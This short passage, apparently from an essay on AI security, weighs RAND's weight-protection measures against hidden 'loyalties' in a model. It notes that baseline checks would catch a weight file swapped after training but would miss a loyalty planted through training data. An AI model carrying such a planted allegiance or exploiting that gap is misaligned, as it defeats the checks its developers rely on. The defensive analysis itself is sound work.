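RAND designed its measures to prevent theft, but some would help here, particularly screening for insider threats and reviewing suppliers. Level 3 also calls for frequent checks of systems against a trusted baseline. A company that checked its weights this way could catch an intruder who swapped the file after training. The check would miss a loyalty introduced through the training data, because the official weights would already contain it.
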